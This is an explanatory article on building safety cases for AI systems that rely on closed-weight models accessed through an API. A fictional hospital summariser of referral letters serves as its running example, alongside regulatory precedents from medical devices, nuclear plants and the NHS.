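# Safety cases for AI systems built on closed-weight models

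## What a safety case is and what a deployer of a closed model cannot see

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars, usually before someone decides whether the system may run. More recently, researchers, governments and AI companies have begun to work out how to write them for AI systems.

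Many AI systems are built on closed-weight models. The developer of such a model does not release its weights, the trained parameters (often billions of numbers) that determine how it responds. Outsiders can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, normally through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. An organisation that builds on the model still has to show that its own system is safe, although it cannot inspect the model or stop the developer from replacing it. Its safety argument has to hold even though a large component is unknown, and somebody has to revise the argument when that component changes.

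### A hospital that summarises letters

One example will serve throughout. The hospital group in it is fictional, and so are all its figures.

The group receives 2,000 referral letters a week. Its software sends each letter to a closed-weight model through an API and gets back a short summary, which a clinician reads. The hazard is a summary that omits a drug allergy mentioned in the letter, because somebody may then prescribe the drug. The group sets a target that at most 1 summary in 1,000 may omit an allergy and reach the clinician uncorrected. At 2,000 letters a week, this allows two such summaries a week, or about a hundred a year.

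The clinician's reading offers limited protection against omissions. An experienced clinician may notice a wrong dose, but when an allergy is missing, the screen looks the same as it would for a patient with no allergies, so the clinician would have to open the original letter to notice. The target therefore covers every omission that reaches the clinician, without assuming that the clinician will catch any of them.

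### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the hospital, it is handier to split two of these further. The objectives become a top claim and the sub-claims that break it down, and the scope becomes context and assumptions.

| Part | What it is | In the hospital's safety case |
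|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The statement that the whole safety case has to establish | The summariser is safe enough for the referral service: at most 1 summary in 1,000 omits an allergy and reaches the clinician uncorrected |
| Sub-claims | Smaller statements that together imply the top claim | The model omits an allergy in at most 2% of summaries. An automatic check flags at least 95% of those omissions. Staff correct every summary that the check flags. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is tolerable |
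| Argument | The reasoning that leads from the sub-claims to the top claim | 2% of summaries × the 5% of omissions that the check misses = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Evidence | Records that support the sub-claims | Results on past letters with known allergies, trials of the check, logs of corrections, the clinical reasoning behind the target |
| Context | The setting and the exact versions for which the claims hold | Referral letters to this hospital group, one version of the model, one prompt, one version of the check |
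| Assumptions | Conditions that the safety case relies on without proving them | Next month's letters resemble the test letters. The model behind the API is still the one that the hospital tested |

In a normal week, on these figures, the model leaves an allergy out of 40 summaries, the check flags 38 of them, and two get through. This assumes that the 95% holds for the omissions this model really makes, on the letters where it makes them. If the model and the check both do badly on the same poorly scanned letters, the check might flag only half of the 40 omissions, and 20 a week would get through, ten times the target. Every test report in the hospital's file could still be accurate, but the top claim would not follow from them, so test results alone do not make a safety case.

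Buhl and colleagues likewise insist, in more general terms, that a safety case has to end in a statement about outcomes, such as "the system is safe enough". Evidence that the designers followed a standard, or that the testers used the best available techniques, can support such a statement but cannot replace it. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the system, which counts as unsafe until somebody gives a convincing argument that it is safe. If the hospital lacks a relevant fact about the model, that gap therefore counts against the system, and the hospital has to find an argument that doesn't depend on the missing fact.

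A safety case usually involves authors, a reviewer inside or outside the organisation who looks for flaws, and a decision-maker, such as a board or regulator, who uses it to allow or refuse the system. In some industries, the authors start before the system exists and keep revising the safety case for as long as the system runs.

### From industrial accidents to frontier AI

Safety cases were first developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport. Regulators in those industries had traditionally set design rules, and a system built to the specification counted as safe. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases made companies responsible for that assessment and required them to explain in their own words why their systems would not cause unacceptable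 harm. The defence, aerospace, software and autonomous vehicle industries adopted the method later. By 2024, the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shown interest in it, as had people in government.

It is less certain that safety cases work than their wide use suggests. Buhl and colleagues, who favour them, concede that there is little empirical evidence that they are effective and that such evidence is hard to produce. Safety cases are recognised best practice in the United Kingdom, and practitioners mostly consider them effective, but this opinion is weak evidence because practitioners write safety cases for a living. Critics say that a good safety case is very difficult to write or review, so a poor one gives false assurance. This criticism is stronger for closed-weight models, because neither the deployer nor the reviewer can inspect the model's internals.

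### Developer, host and deployer

Up to three organisations are involved in producing the hospital's summaries. The developer trains the model and controls its versions. The host, which may be the developer or a cloud platform, runs the servers the model runs on. The deployer builds or operates a system that uses the model and must argue that this system is safe. Here the deployer is the hospital group. Laws may use the word "deployer" more narrowly.

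Most writing on safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, addresses the developer. Buhl and colleagues explicitly write for "frontier AI developers", which they define as organisations that design and train complete systems, and a footnote excludes companies that build products on top of those systems. The system description in their example safety case therefore includes the number of parameters, the amount of computation used in training, the source of the training text and the method of fine-tuning, none of which the hospital could provide without outside help.

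The specimen also concerns a different kind of harm. Its threshold is a 10⁻⁷ probability per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths, and its central argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. This "inability argument" may be a sound way to reason about catastrophe, but it doesn't help the hospital, where the model may omit an allergy because it is not capable enough, or because it is capable but unreliable. A developer could therefore publish an excellent safety case of this type without adding any support for the hospital's top claim.

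A deployer can reuse some of the example safety case. It allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, plus a margin for further training, and requires a new safety case once the system has used up that allowance. A deployer can set similar limits but may have no way to tell when the developer has crossed them.

### What the deployer lacks

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) points out that each party in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages. This leaves the hospital with five large gaps.

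The hospital does not have the model's weights, so it cannot study the model's internal workings or keep a copy to run after the developer shuts the model down. It does not have the training data either, so if the model does well on a set of old referral letters, the hospital cannot check whether those letters, or similar ones, were in the training text. It also lacks the code for the model and for the software that surrounds the model on the host's servers. It knows only as much about the developer's internal tests as the developer chooses to release.

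Deployers most easily forget that they cannot see the serving configuration. A host can compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by storing the weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation) or by removing some of them (pruning). The developer or the host can also put standing instructions ahead of the deployer's own prompt, or filter inputs and outputs. Neumann and Singh give the example of a content-moderation service that looks like a single component from outside but contains a model, filters that process its output, queues for human review and layers of customisation. What the hospital calls "the model" may also be made up of several components.

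These hidden parts also affect one another. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a workplace chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the material as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. The remark about a stressful week ends up as a high-priority case with a formal report. This can happen without any component malfunctioning, so testing each one separately might not reveal the problem.

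The hospital can test the whole system without seeing any of this, by feeding letters in and counting the missing allergies. Neumann and Singh accept that examining an application as a whole gets around the problem of the hidden chain, but they note that the tester learns that something went wrong without learning how. If the hospital knew why the model dropped an allergy, it could reason about letters it had never tested. Without the cause, its safety case has to rely much more on the assumption that future letters resemble past ones.

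Open weights would reveal only part of what a closed model's deployer cannot see. Neumann and Singh note that a model with public weights can still be served through interfaces and intermediate processing that outsiders cannot inspect. A deployer that runs the model on its own machines avoids most of this problem, but one that rents it from a host may not.

### What the deployer still controls

The hospital still controls a good deal. It writes the prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every letter, and can use it to require a separate line for allergies. It chooses which documents to retrieve and add, such as the patient's existing record. It decides which tools the model may use, and can give the model none, so that no output can alter a patient's file. It can build guards, which are separate components under its own control that check the model's output or limit what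 it can do. The automatic allergy check in the table is one example. The hospital also decides who reviews the summaries and what material the reviewers have.

It also chooses the snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a model name that the developer can point at a different snapshot. In 2025, Anthropic offered the alias "claude-3-7-sonnet-latest" beside the snapshot "claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219". The alias moved automatically to the most recent snapshot, and Anthropic advised customers to name a specific version in production. OpenAI has used similar pairs. *Deprecations*, its running list of model shutdowns, shows that "gpt-4-turbo-preview" pointed to the snapshot "gpt-4-0125-preview".

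A hospital that calls a model through an alias does not control which version it gets, so its test results may describe a version that no longer answers its calls. The obvious precaution is to call a snapshot. Snapshot identifiers used to include a date as a rule, but Anthropic has issued them without one since its Claude 4.6 generation. An identifier without a date can therefore still refer to a fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the underlying model stays constant for as long as the identifier exists, a guarantee that does not extend to aliases. The hospital has to take this guarantee largely on trust because it cannot compare weights. Even if the model stays constant, a change elsewhere in the service could still cause a silent update (a change in behaviour that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and date).

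The deployer has firm control over the other items only if it keeps them on its own systems. OpenAI used to let customers store reusable prompts and run their evaluations on its platform. In June 2026 it announced that both services would shut down on 30 November. A hospital that had kept its only copy of the prompt and its allergy tests there would have to move part of its safety case within six months, even if the model had not changed.

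### Fine-tuning, and its end at OpenAI

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, appears to let the deployer change the model itself. OpenAI sells a supervised form through its API, in which the customer supplies example inputs with correct responses and receives a customised model. The hospital could upload a few hundred letters, each with a summary in which a clinician had recorded every allergy.

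The training runs on the developer's or the host's servers, and the customer never sees the weights before or after. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, uses a low-rank method that adjusts only a subset of the parameters. The tuned model may omit fewer allergies overall, or it may omit fewer from letters like the training examples and more from others. The hospital would have to test the tuned model to find out, because it is a new version and results for the original may not apply to it.

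OpenAI is also withdrawing the option. It opened fine-tuning for GPT‑4o, then its leading model, in August 2024 (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). On 7 May 2026, it announced that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning and closed it that day to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July, it stopped new training jobs for organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

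Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last training jobs.

A host's terms can differ from the developer's. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on the Microsoft Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) told current customers that they could keep fine-tuning those two models on Microsoft's platform, and mentioned an earlier promise to keep fine-tuned models running after retirement. The post appeared ten weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so a deployer should confirm that the offer still stands before basing a safety case on it.

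For a customer who deals with OpenAI directly, the order of the dates matters more than the dates themselves. Once self-serve training has closed and the old base model has gone, the customer cannot repeat the fine-tuning on a successor. If the hospital had relied on a tuned model to keep omissions under 2%, it would have to reach that figure again by changing the prompt and the retrieved documents for a model it cannot train. Otherwise, it would have to build a better guard and argue for a different split between the model and the guard.

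## How regulated industries accept software they cannot inspect

Engineers faced a version of the hospital's problem long before language models existed. A company may build patient monitors on an operating system whose code it has never seen. A nuclear plant may install a temperature sensor without access to the program running on the sensor's microprocessor. Safety engineers call such components commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products, which suppliers develop for a general market and buyers take as is. The buyer still needs a safety case for the whole machine, so regulators and standards bodies have had to decide what evidence the buyer may offer instead of inspecting the software.

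### Software of unknown provenance

The international standard IEC 62304 governs how manufacturers develop and maintain medical device software. It calls a bought-in component software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) defines SOUP as widely available third-party software that was not developed for a medical device.

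The manufacturer first writes down what the component must do, how well it must perform and what hardware it needs. It then plans how to integrate and test the component, and includes it in the device's risk analysis. Once the component is in the product, the manufacturer keeps it on a register, checks whether any fault the supplier publishes affects safety, and analyses the risks again when the component changes.

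The manufacturer can conclude from this that the device is acceptably safe with that version of the component inside it, but not that the component is good software. The conclusion holds if the written requirements cover everything that matters for safety, and if the supplier reports the component's faults and does not change the installed version. The hospital could do the early steps now by requiring the model to list every drug allergy in a letter, testing this on letters with known allergies, and recording the model snapshot in a register.

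Stirbu and colleagues propose treating machine-learning models as SOUP too, whether the manufacturer installs the model as a library, loads it as data or calls it as a service. They want the model's developer to document the input data, the algorithm's design and the output decisions in enough detail for the manufacturer to control the risks. If the developer supplies a validation data set, the manufacturer should use it to check that the model is integrated correctly. After release, the manufacturer may also have to monitor the model for emerging bias.

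The proposal is brief, and Stirbu and colleagues do not test it on a device. Its weak point for the hospital is that it puts a service in the same category as a library, although a library stays in the product until the manufacturer replaces it and a service runs on somebody else's servers. The hospital also has neither the training data nor the model, and Stirbu and colleagues concede that a manufacturer may need both to confirm that its monitoring suits the model.

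The standard is unlikely to settle the matter soon. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, the 2006 text, as amended in 2015, was still current in July 2026. Manufacturers that treat a language model as SOUP are therefore still applying those rules. The committee had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft of a second edition and was preparing another draft, so publication may not come until 2029.

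### The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, addresses a similar problem in *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), first issued in 1999. It defines off-the-shelf software as a generally available component for which the device manufacturer cannot claim complete control over the software's life cycle. The manufacturer is still responsible for the safety of the device.

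The FDA recommends that the manufacturer identify the component by title, version, release date and patch number, and explain why it suits the device and what its limitations are. The manufacturer should also supply test plans, test results and a current list of defects. If it allows several versions of the component, it should validate the device with each one. Ideally, the device checks on start-up that all its software has the right title, version and configuration. If any of these is wrong, the device warns the operator and shuts down to a safe state.

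The FDA asks for more when a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. The manufacturer must then provide assurance that the supplier's development methods were adequate, for example by reviewing the supplier's design documents. It must also show how it will keep the component supported if the supplier changes or abandons it. The FDA assesses the level of risk before taking any risk controls into account. If the hospital's summariser were a medical device in the United States, the hospital would therefore have to meet the stricter requirements even with the automatic allergy check, because a missed allergy can be fatal.

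The allergy check could still help at a later stage. The FDA warns that off-the-shelf software may be inappropriate if the manufacturer cannot get assurance about the supplier's methods and the risk remaining after all controls is also unacceptable. Because both conditions must be met, a manufacturer that knows little about how its supplier works may still have an argument if its own controls are strong enough.

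The FDA accepts that "black-box" tests, which look only at inputs and outputs, can support some claims about a component. But when a new component is introduced, it recommends repeating the earlier tests on the whole system (a full regression test), because unknown logic inside the component may affect other parts of the system.

The FDA guidance is not binding, and it leaves artificial intelligence to later documents. One of its examples is a retinal screening product that uses machine learning, but the off-the-shelf parts are the cloud platform and the operating systems. The example therefore does not address what happens when the model itself is off-the-shelf.

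### Generative models inside medical devices

The FDA has now begun to ask how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the discussion paper that the agency released on 18 August 2026, some of them about third-party models. On the web page that introduces the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The FDA is taking comments until 19 October 2026 and has not yet given its own answers to the questions.

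According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper's approach to risk combines how strongly a tool steers its user towards an action with how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. The hospital's summariser would rate low for steering, because it recommends nothing, but high for consequences.

The FDA recognises many of the gaps the hospital faces with a bought-in model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that a third party's model may affect refusals, output formatting and version control in ways that matter for safety, while the device company may have little access to information about the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the developer may also change the model without the device company asking. The FDA wants to know how manufacturers should detect and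 evaluate such changes. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering responses that range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. Pre-agreed change plans are one possibility.

An advisory committee told the FDA that the evidence for a generative device should include error rates, hallucination rates and measures of repeatability. It recognised that companies might struggle to provide these for a third party's model, and suggested that information about the training data might then be important. The hospital can count omissions but has no access to the training data, so it would find this information harder to provide than the evidence the committee first asked for.

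The FDA's most concrete idea is a master file for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Suppliers of off-the-shelf software can already send confidential details of their development and validation directly to the FDA, which consults those details when it reviews a customer's device. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared the idea to an arrangement used for drugs, where a maker of gel capsules, for example, may not want to share its ingredients with the drug's manufacturer. Model developers could take part voluntarily and keep their secrets from their customers.

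Such a file would help the regulator more than the deployer. The reviewer would know things about the model that the author of the safety case did not, and might reject an unsafe device whose safety case looked sound. The hospital could refer to the file but could not use its contents to work out which letters the model is likely to get wrong.

### Proven in use

Another route relies on a component's record in service. IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, used in process plants and many other industries. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. A component not developed to the standard may still qualify if its operating record shows it is "proven in use".

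The evidence is a service record for one specific configuration of the component, which must show how long it ran, under what conditions, and how it failed. An engineer then analyses any differences between the earlier uses and the new one, and concludes that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the required SIL. A systematic fault is a design mistake that causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances arise, unlike a failure caused by wear.

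Reasoning from a record of past use suits a pressure transmitter, because thousands of identical units may run the same program for years in similar pipes, doing one specified job. If the manufacturer changes the program, somebody has to show that the old record still applies. The reasoning also assumes that users notice and report failures, since unreported wrong readings make the transmitter look more reliable than it is.

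### Smart instruments in UK nuclear plants

British nuclear regulators treat prior use as only one of several kinds of evidence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), covers "smart devices", its term for sensors, relays, controllers and similar parts that contain a microprocessor or programmed chip. The user can adjust some settings but cannot add or modify functions. *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs* gives radiation monitors, temperature sensors and uninterruptible power supplies as examples.

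The plant operator has to build its justification on two "legs". For "production excellence", it shows that the manufacturer developed the device well, usually by comparing the manufacturer's practices with IEC 61508. For "independent confidence building", people independent of the supplier examine and test the finished device. ONR may demand less of one leg if the other is stronger, but both have to be sound.

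Where the manufacturer's practices fall short, the operator can compensate. Bowell, in *UK licensing challenges*, mentions reviews of staff CVs, extra module tests by the manufacturer, and statistical tests by either the manufacturer or the operator. The hardest gap to fill is usually missing source code, which the manufacturer may regard as a trade secret. The evidence ONR accepts in place of source code depends on the device's safety class.

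| Safety class | Development evidence | If the operator cannot get the source code |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (lowest) | Suitable for SIL 1 | A broader set of other checks may be enough, such as additional tests of the running device |
| 2 | Suitable for SIL 2 | Statistical testing may be appropriate, once all reasonably practicable attempts to get the code have failed |
| 1 (highest) | Suitable for SIL 3 | ONR describes no substitute; its example measures include analysis of the code |

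This is the closest precedent for a closed model, but a manufacturer that withholds its code still has to cooperate with the assessment of how it developed the device. ONR expects suppliers to provide significant information. Its concession on source code excuses the operator from one technique, but the production leg still applies. The hospital would need comparable evidence about how the developer built the model.

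ONR also limits the failure rate that an operator may claim for a computer-based system. Without a robust justification, it expects the operator to claim nothing better than about 3 failures in every 10 demands. Even with one, it considers 1 failure in 10,000 demands the best that anybody can justify for a single system with current techniques. Demonstrating that rate with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure.

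ONR advises inspectors to be wary when an operator multiplies the risk reductions from several low-integrity systems, because their software may fail together and the likelihood of this is hard to estimate. For such systems combined, ONR expects a claim no better than about 1 in 10, unless the operator justifies each one as a full safety system. The hospital multiplies risk reductions in this way to reach its target of 1 in 1,000. If neither the model nor the allergy check had a strong justification of its own, an inspector applying this rule would accept a claim of only about 1 in 10, a hundred times worse than the target.

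### England's two safety cases

Most of these routes put the burden on a manufacturer or a plant operator, but the National Health Service (NHS) in England also places duties on hospitals that use software. Its standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them, including NHS trusts and primary care providers.

The manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer, keeps a log of hazards and writes a clinical safety case report. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires these documents to be good enough for the deploying organisation to make its own informed assessment. That organisation then considers its staff, patients and ways of working, and produces its own safety case. This concludes that the system is acceptably safe in that setting, which the manufacturer could not have established alone. Digital Health News' *NHS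 England launches digital clinical safety standards review* quotes a 2024 letter in which a health minister described the duty as running through the life of the technology, "including version upgrades".

The arrangement depends on manufacturers understanding the hazards of their products and disclosing them. If the hospital group were in England, it would probably have to meet both standards, because it built the summariser itself. The company that trained the model sells a general-purpose service and may not count as the manufacturer of a health IT system, so it may not have to give the hospital a hazard log. In that case, the hospital would have to compile one without being able to inspect the model.

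The legal force of the standards is less clear than their wording suggests. NHS England's guide for adopters, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, last reviewed in January 2023, describes compliance as legally required. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. This is a weaker duty than compliance. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with such standards, in force from 7 July 2025, and extended it to IT providers from 5 February 2026, but NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions.

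The consultation on those revisions closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, and NHS England will publish a response before it revises the standards. It already accepts that the standards do not adequately address artificial intelligence. All 11 of its focus groups wanted clinical risk management to remain mandatory, and all of them identified gaps in the standards' scope. AI governance was among those gaps.

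### Four assumptions, applied to an API

These routes developed around products that a buyer installs and keeps. To varying degrees, they rely on a fixed version, a narrow function, a published list of faults and a record of comparable use. A closed model behind an API partly meets the requirement for a fixed version and falls short on the other three.

A deployer, such as a hospital, that calls a fixed snapshot of a model can name the version in its safety case, and its software can stop if a reply carries a different identifier. This resembles the start-up check that the FDA recommends, but the hospital is checking a label, while a manufacturer with an installed copy can check the file itself. ONR wants the independent checks done on the final delivered product, but the hospital never receives the model. The hospital also doesn't choose when the version is retired. Calls to a retired model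 fail, whereas an old sensor keeps working after its supplier stops making it.

The model does not meet the assumption that a component has a narrow function. ONR's approach to smart devices takes advantage of their relatively simple functions, and ONR expects the operator to show that any functions unrelated to safety cannot interfere with the safety functions. A model that summarises letters can also write poems and computer code, and the hospital cannot remove those abilities or show that they are irrelevant. Breadth alone need not rule a component out. The FDA's guidance covers general-purpose operating systems, although it warns that their unused functions make errors more likely. But a device manufacturer can usually specify exactly what it needs from an operating system. The requirement to include every allergy in a summary is clear, but doctors can mention an allergy in countless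 ways, so a correct summary of one letter gives limited assurance about the next. The hospital can narrow the system around the model by fixing the prompt and withholding tools, but this does not narrow the model itself.

An entry in an ordinary fault list identifies a version, the conditions that trigger the fault and often a patch. A developer could publish its model's known weaknesses in this form, but most language model errors do not fit it. The model may omit an allergy from one letter and include it in a nearly identical one, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. The relevant SOUP duty is to evaluate the faults a supplier publishes, so a hospital whose supplier published none could complete this step without learning about any of the model's faults. The hospital would do better to keep its own list of letters the model got wrong and run every new version on them.

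**Comparable operating history.** Most requests to a popular model have nothing to do with referral letters, so they are weak evidence here, even if they far outnumber any pressure transmitter's readings. The developer or host holds whatever records exist, and users seldom report omissions they don't notice. Other hospitals' experience would be more relevant if they used the same snapshot with similar prompts and letters and recorded their failures.

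The hospital can also build its own operating history. A year on one snapshot would give it about 104,000 summaries, but a summary counts as evidence only if somebody has checked it against the original letter. When the developer retires that snapshot, the hospital cannot show how much of this history applies to the replacement, because it cannot see what has changed.

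## Building the argument around a model that is not trusted

The hospital cannot see inside the model or find out what changed between two versions, so its safety case should depend on as few facts about the model as possible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend this for AI in general in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They distinguish "safe AI", where engineers try to make the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", where engineers treat the model as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. They doubt that anybody can make an opaque model trustworthy enough, so they focus on the system around it. The hospital has even more reason to do so, because only the developer can work on the model.

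### Start with what could hurt a patient

The work begins with the harm the whole system could do, before anyone measures the model. One of the organising questions in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) is "What is the system?" The hospital's system runs from the arrival of a letter to the clinician's decision. It includes the scanner that turns paper into text, the software that matches each letter to a patient, the prompt, the model, the allergy check, the staff who correct summaries and the screen the clinician reads. A mistake in any of these can hide an allergy, even if the model works perfectly.

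The model could also invent an allergy, which might lead a clinician to withhold the best drug, or it could leave out an urgent symptom. Each hazard needs its own claim and its own target, because a check for missing allergies would not detect a missing symptom. The hospital can list these hazards because the summariser has one job. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that a specific purpose lets engineers identify the possible harms, estimate their size and work out how dependable the system has to be. The hospital could not derive a target of 1 in 1,000 from the model's general qualities, such as a high score on a public benchmark.

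An omission injures a patient only after a series of failures. The model leaves the allergy out, the check does not flag the summary, the clinician prescribes the drug without opening the letter, and the pharmacist does not notice. The hospital can put a barrier at each of these steps.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the order in which safety engineers usually handle a hazard: eliminate it if possible, otherwise make it less likely or less severe, then decide who accepts the remaining risk. The hospital can partly eliminate its hazard by showing the allergy field of the patient record beside every summary, copied straight from the database. The clinician could then see every allergy already on file, whatever the model wrote. The summary could still omit an allergy that appears only in the letter, and a hurried clinician might read only the summary,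 so the target of 1 in 1,000 stays in place. Some risk will remain under any design, so *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) bases assurance on avoiding "unacceptable risk" rather than on showing that a system has no risk.

### Claims that hold whatever the model returns

The hospital next divides its claims into model-independent claims, which hold whatever text the model returns, and model-dependent claims, which hold only if the model behaves in a certain way. To sort them, the hospital can imagine replacing the model with a program that always returns the most harmful text possible. The claim "no summary can change a prescription" would still be true if the software only displays summaries, but the claim "the model omits an allergy in at most 2% of summaries" would be false.

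In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction. They reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence that safety cases use. A "control-based" claim relies on restrictions around the AI, such as denying it network access. An "intrinsic" claim relies on the AI's own properties, for example that its training makes it refuse certain requests. If a separate filter blocks those requests instead, Lee and colleagues count the claim as control-based.

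A deployer of a closed model, such as a hospital, should be stricter about which claims it treats as model-independent. The developer's filter runs on servers that the hospital cannot inspect, and the developer can alter the filter. The hospital should therefore treat claims about the filter as model-dependent, and reserve the model-independent group for claims about restrictions that it controls and can examine.

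Model-independent claims usually support tighter reasoning. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends deductive steps, in which the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. The hospital can reason this way about access rights. If the summariser's account cannot write to the patient database, no summary can alter a record through that account. Concluding from 500 good summaries that the next will also be good is inductive, because the next letter may differ from all 500.

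A worst-case calculation shows how much each group contributes to meeting the target. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 letters a week mention a drug allergy. The claimed omission rate of 2% of all summaries, or 40 a week, means that the model drops the allergy from 1 in 10 of these letters. Suppose also that the automatic check flags 95% of omissions, whichever allergies the model leaves out, and that staff correct all the flagged ones. Even if the model dropped every allergy, only 20 omissions a week would get through, or 1 in 100 summaries. The hospital therefore needs the claim about the model's behaviour only for the further tenfold reduction that the target requires.

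Some claims in the safety case for a useful system will always depend on the model. The hospital could meet its target without relying on the model by having staff summarise every letter, but then it would have no reason to buy access. It can aim to keep its claims about the model few, modest and easy to test.

### Four safeguards and how they fail

Four kinds of safeguard can support the model-independent claims: limits on what an output can trigger, rule-based checks, fallback to a simpler process, and human review. Engineers also call these architectural safeguards, as in the title of *Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components*.

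Limits on what an output can trigger are usually the easiest to implement. Lee and colleagues give examples such as preventing an AI system from sending commands to industrial equipment, reaching outside databases or running unapproved tools. The hospital can make its summaries display-only. This stops software from acting on a bad summary, but this hazard causes harm through clinicians' decisions, and a clinician can still act on what the summary says.

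Such limits can also weaken over time. Suppose a colleague later lets the software copy each summary's allergy line into empty patient records. If the model omits codeine from its summary of one letter, the patient's record will lack codeine too. If the model makes the same omission in a second letter's summary, the check will miss it, because it will be comparing the summary with data that came from the model.

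A rule-based check therefore needs trusted data that the model did not produce and that somebody keeps correct. The hospital's check reads the allergy field of the patient record and looks for each listed drug in the summary. An engineer can inspect the whole rule, but it can still fail. If the record says "penicillin" and the letter and summary give a brand name, the check raises a false alarm. If the summary says "no allergy to penicillin", a check that searches only for the drug's name will wrongly pass it.

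A correct rule also gives the wrong answer if it starts from the wrong facts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, warn about guards that share a faulty picture of the world with the AI they guard. If the hospital's software matches a letter to the wrong patient, the check will compare the summary with another patient's allergies. If the hospital adds a second check that searches the letter for words such as "allergic", this check and the model will both work from the same scanned text, so a smudge on the page can make both fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes a similar problem in robotics, where duplicate components may rely on the same software, communication link, calibration or power supply.

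Because of such shared faults, the hospital cannot safely multiply the model's omission rate by the check's miss rate. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that, in practice, nobody can validate the independence of two components. To confirm that the model and the check fail together only once in 1,000 summaries, the hospital would have to count their joint failures directly, even if it had tested each part separately. The hospital should at least test the check on the model's own omissions. If it instead deletes allergies at random from good summaries, it will miss any tendency of the model and the check to fail on the same letters.

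Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish "assuredly guarded" systems, whose guard has strong assurance, from "unassuredly guarded" ones. If the guard is a second language model that checks the letter for missing allergies, the system would probably be unassuredly guarded. The second model could recognise that "came out in a rash on amoxicillin" describes an allergy, which a keyword list might miss, but the hospital would then have two models it cannot inspect. The technique is already familiar, and a financial analytics practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described using several models to cross-check one another. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that many AI functions will need AI-based checkers, and want these to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. If the hospital cannot show this about its second model, it can use the model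 to catch extra omissions but should claim little for it in the safety case.

When a check fails or cannot run, the system needs a simpler process to fall back on. At the hospital, staff read the letter and write the summary themselves. Lee and colleagues describe a matching type of claim, that a system is safe within tested limits and that outside them it halts, reduces its service or hands over to a person. The claim depends on noticing when the system has left those limits, because the fallback won't start if nobody flags an omission.

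The fallback also has to handle the full workload. If writing a summary by hand takes four minutes, 2,000 letters a week take about 133 hours, or more than three full-time staff. A hospital that has moved those people to other work would not have enough staff to run the fallback. Stopping the service may also cause harm, because urgent referrals would wait. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous if a robot is balancing or carrying a load.

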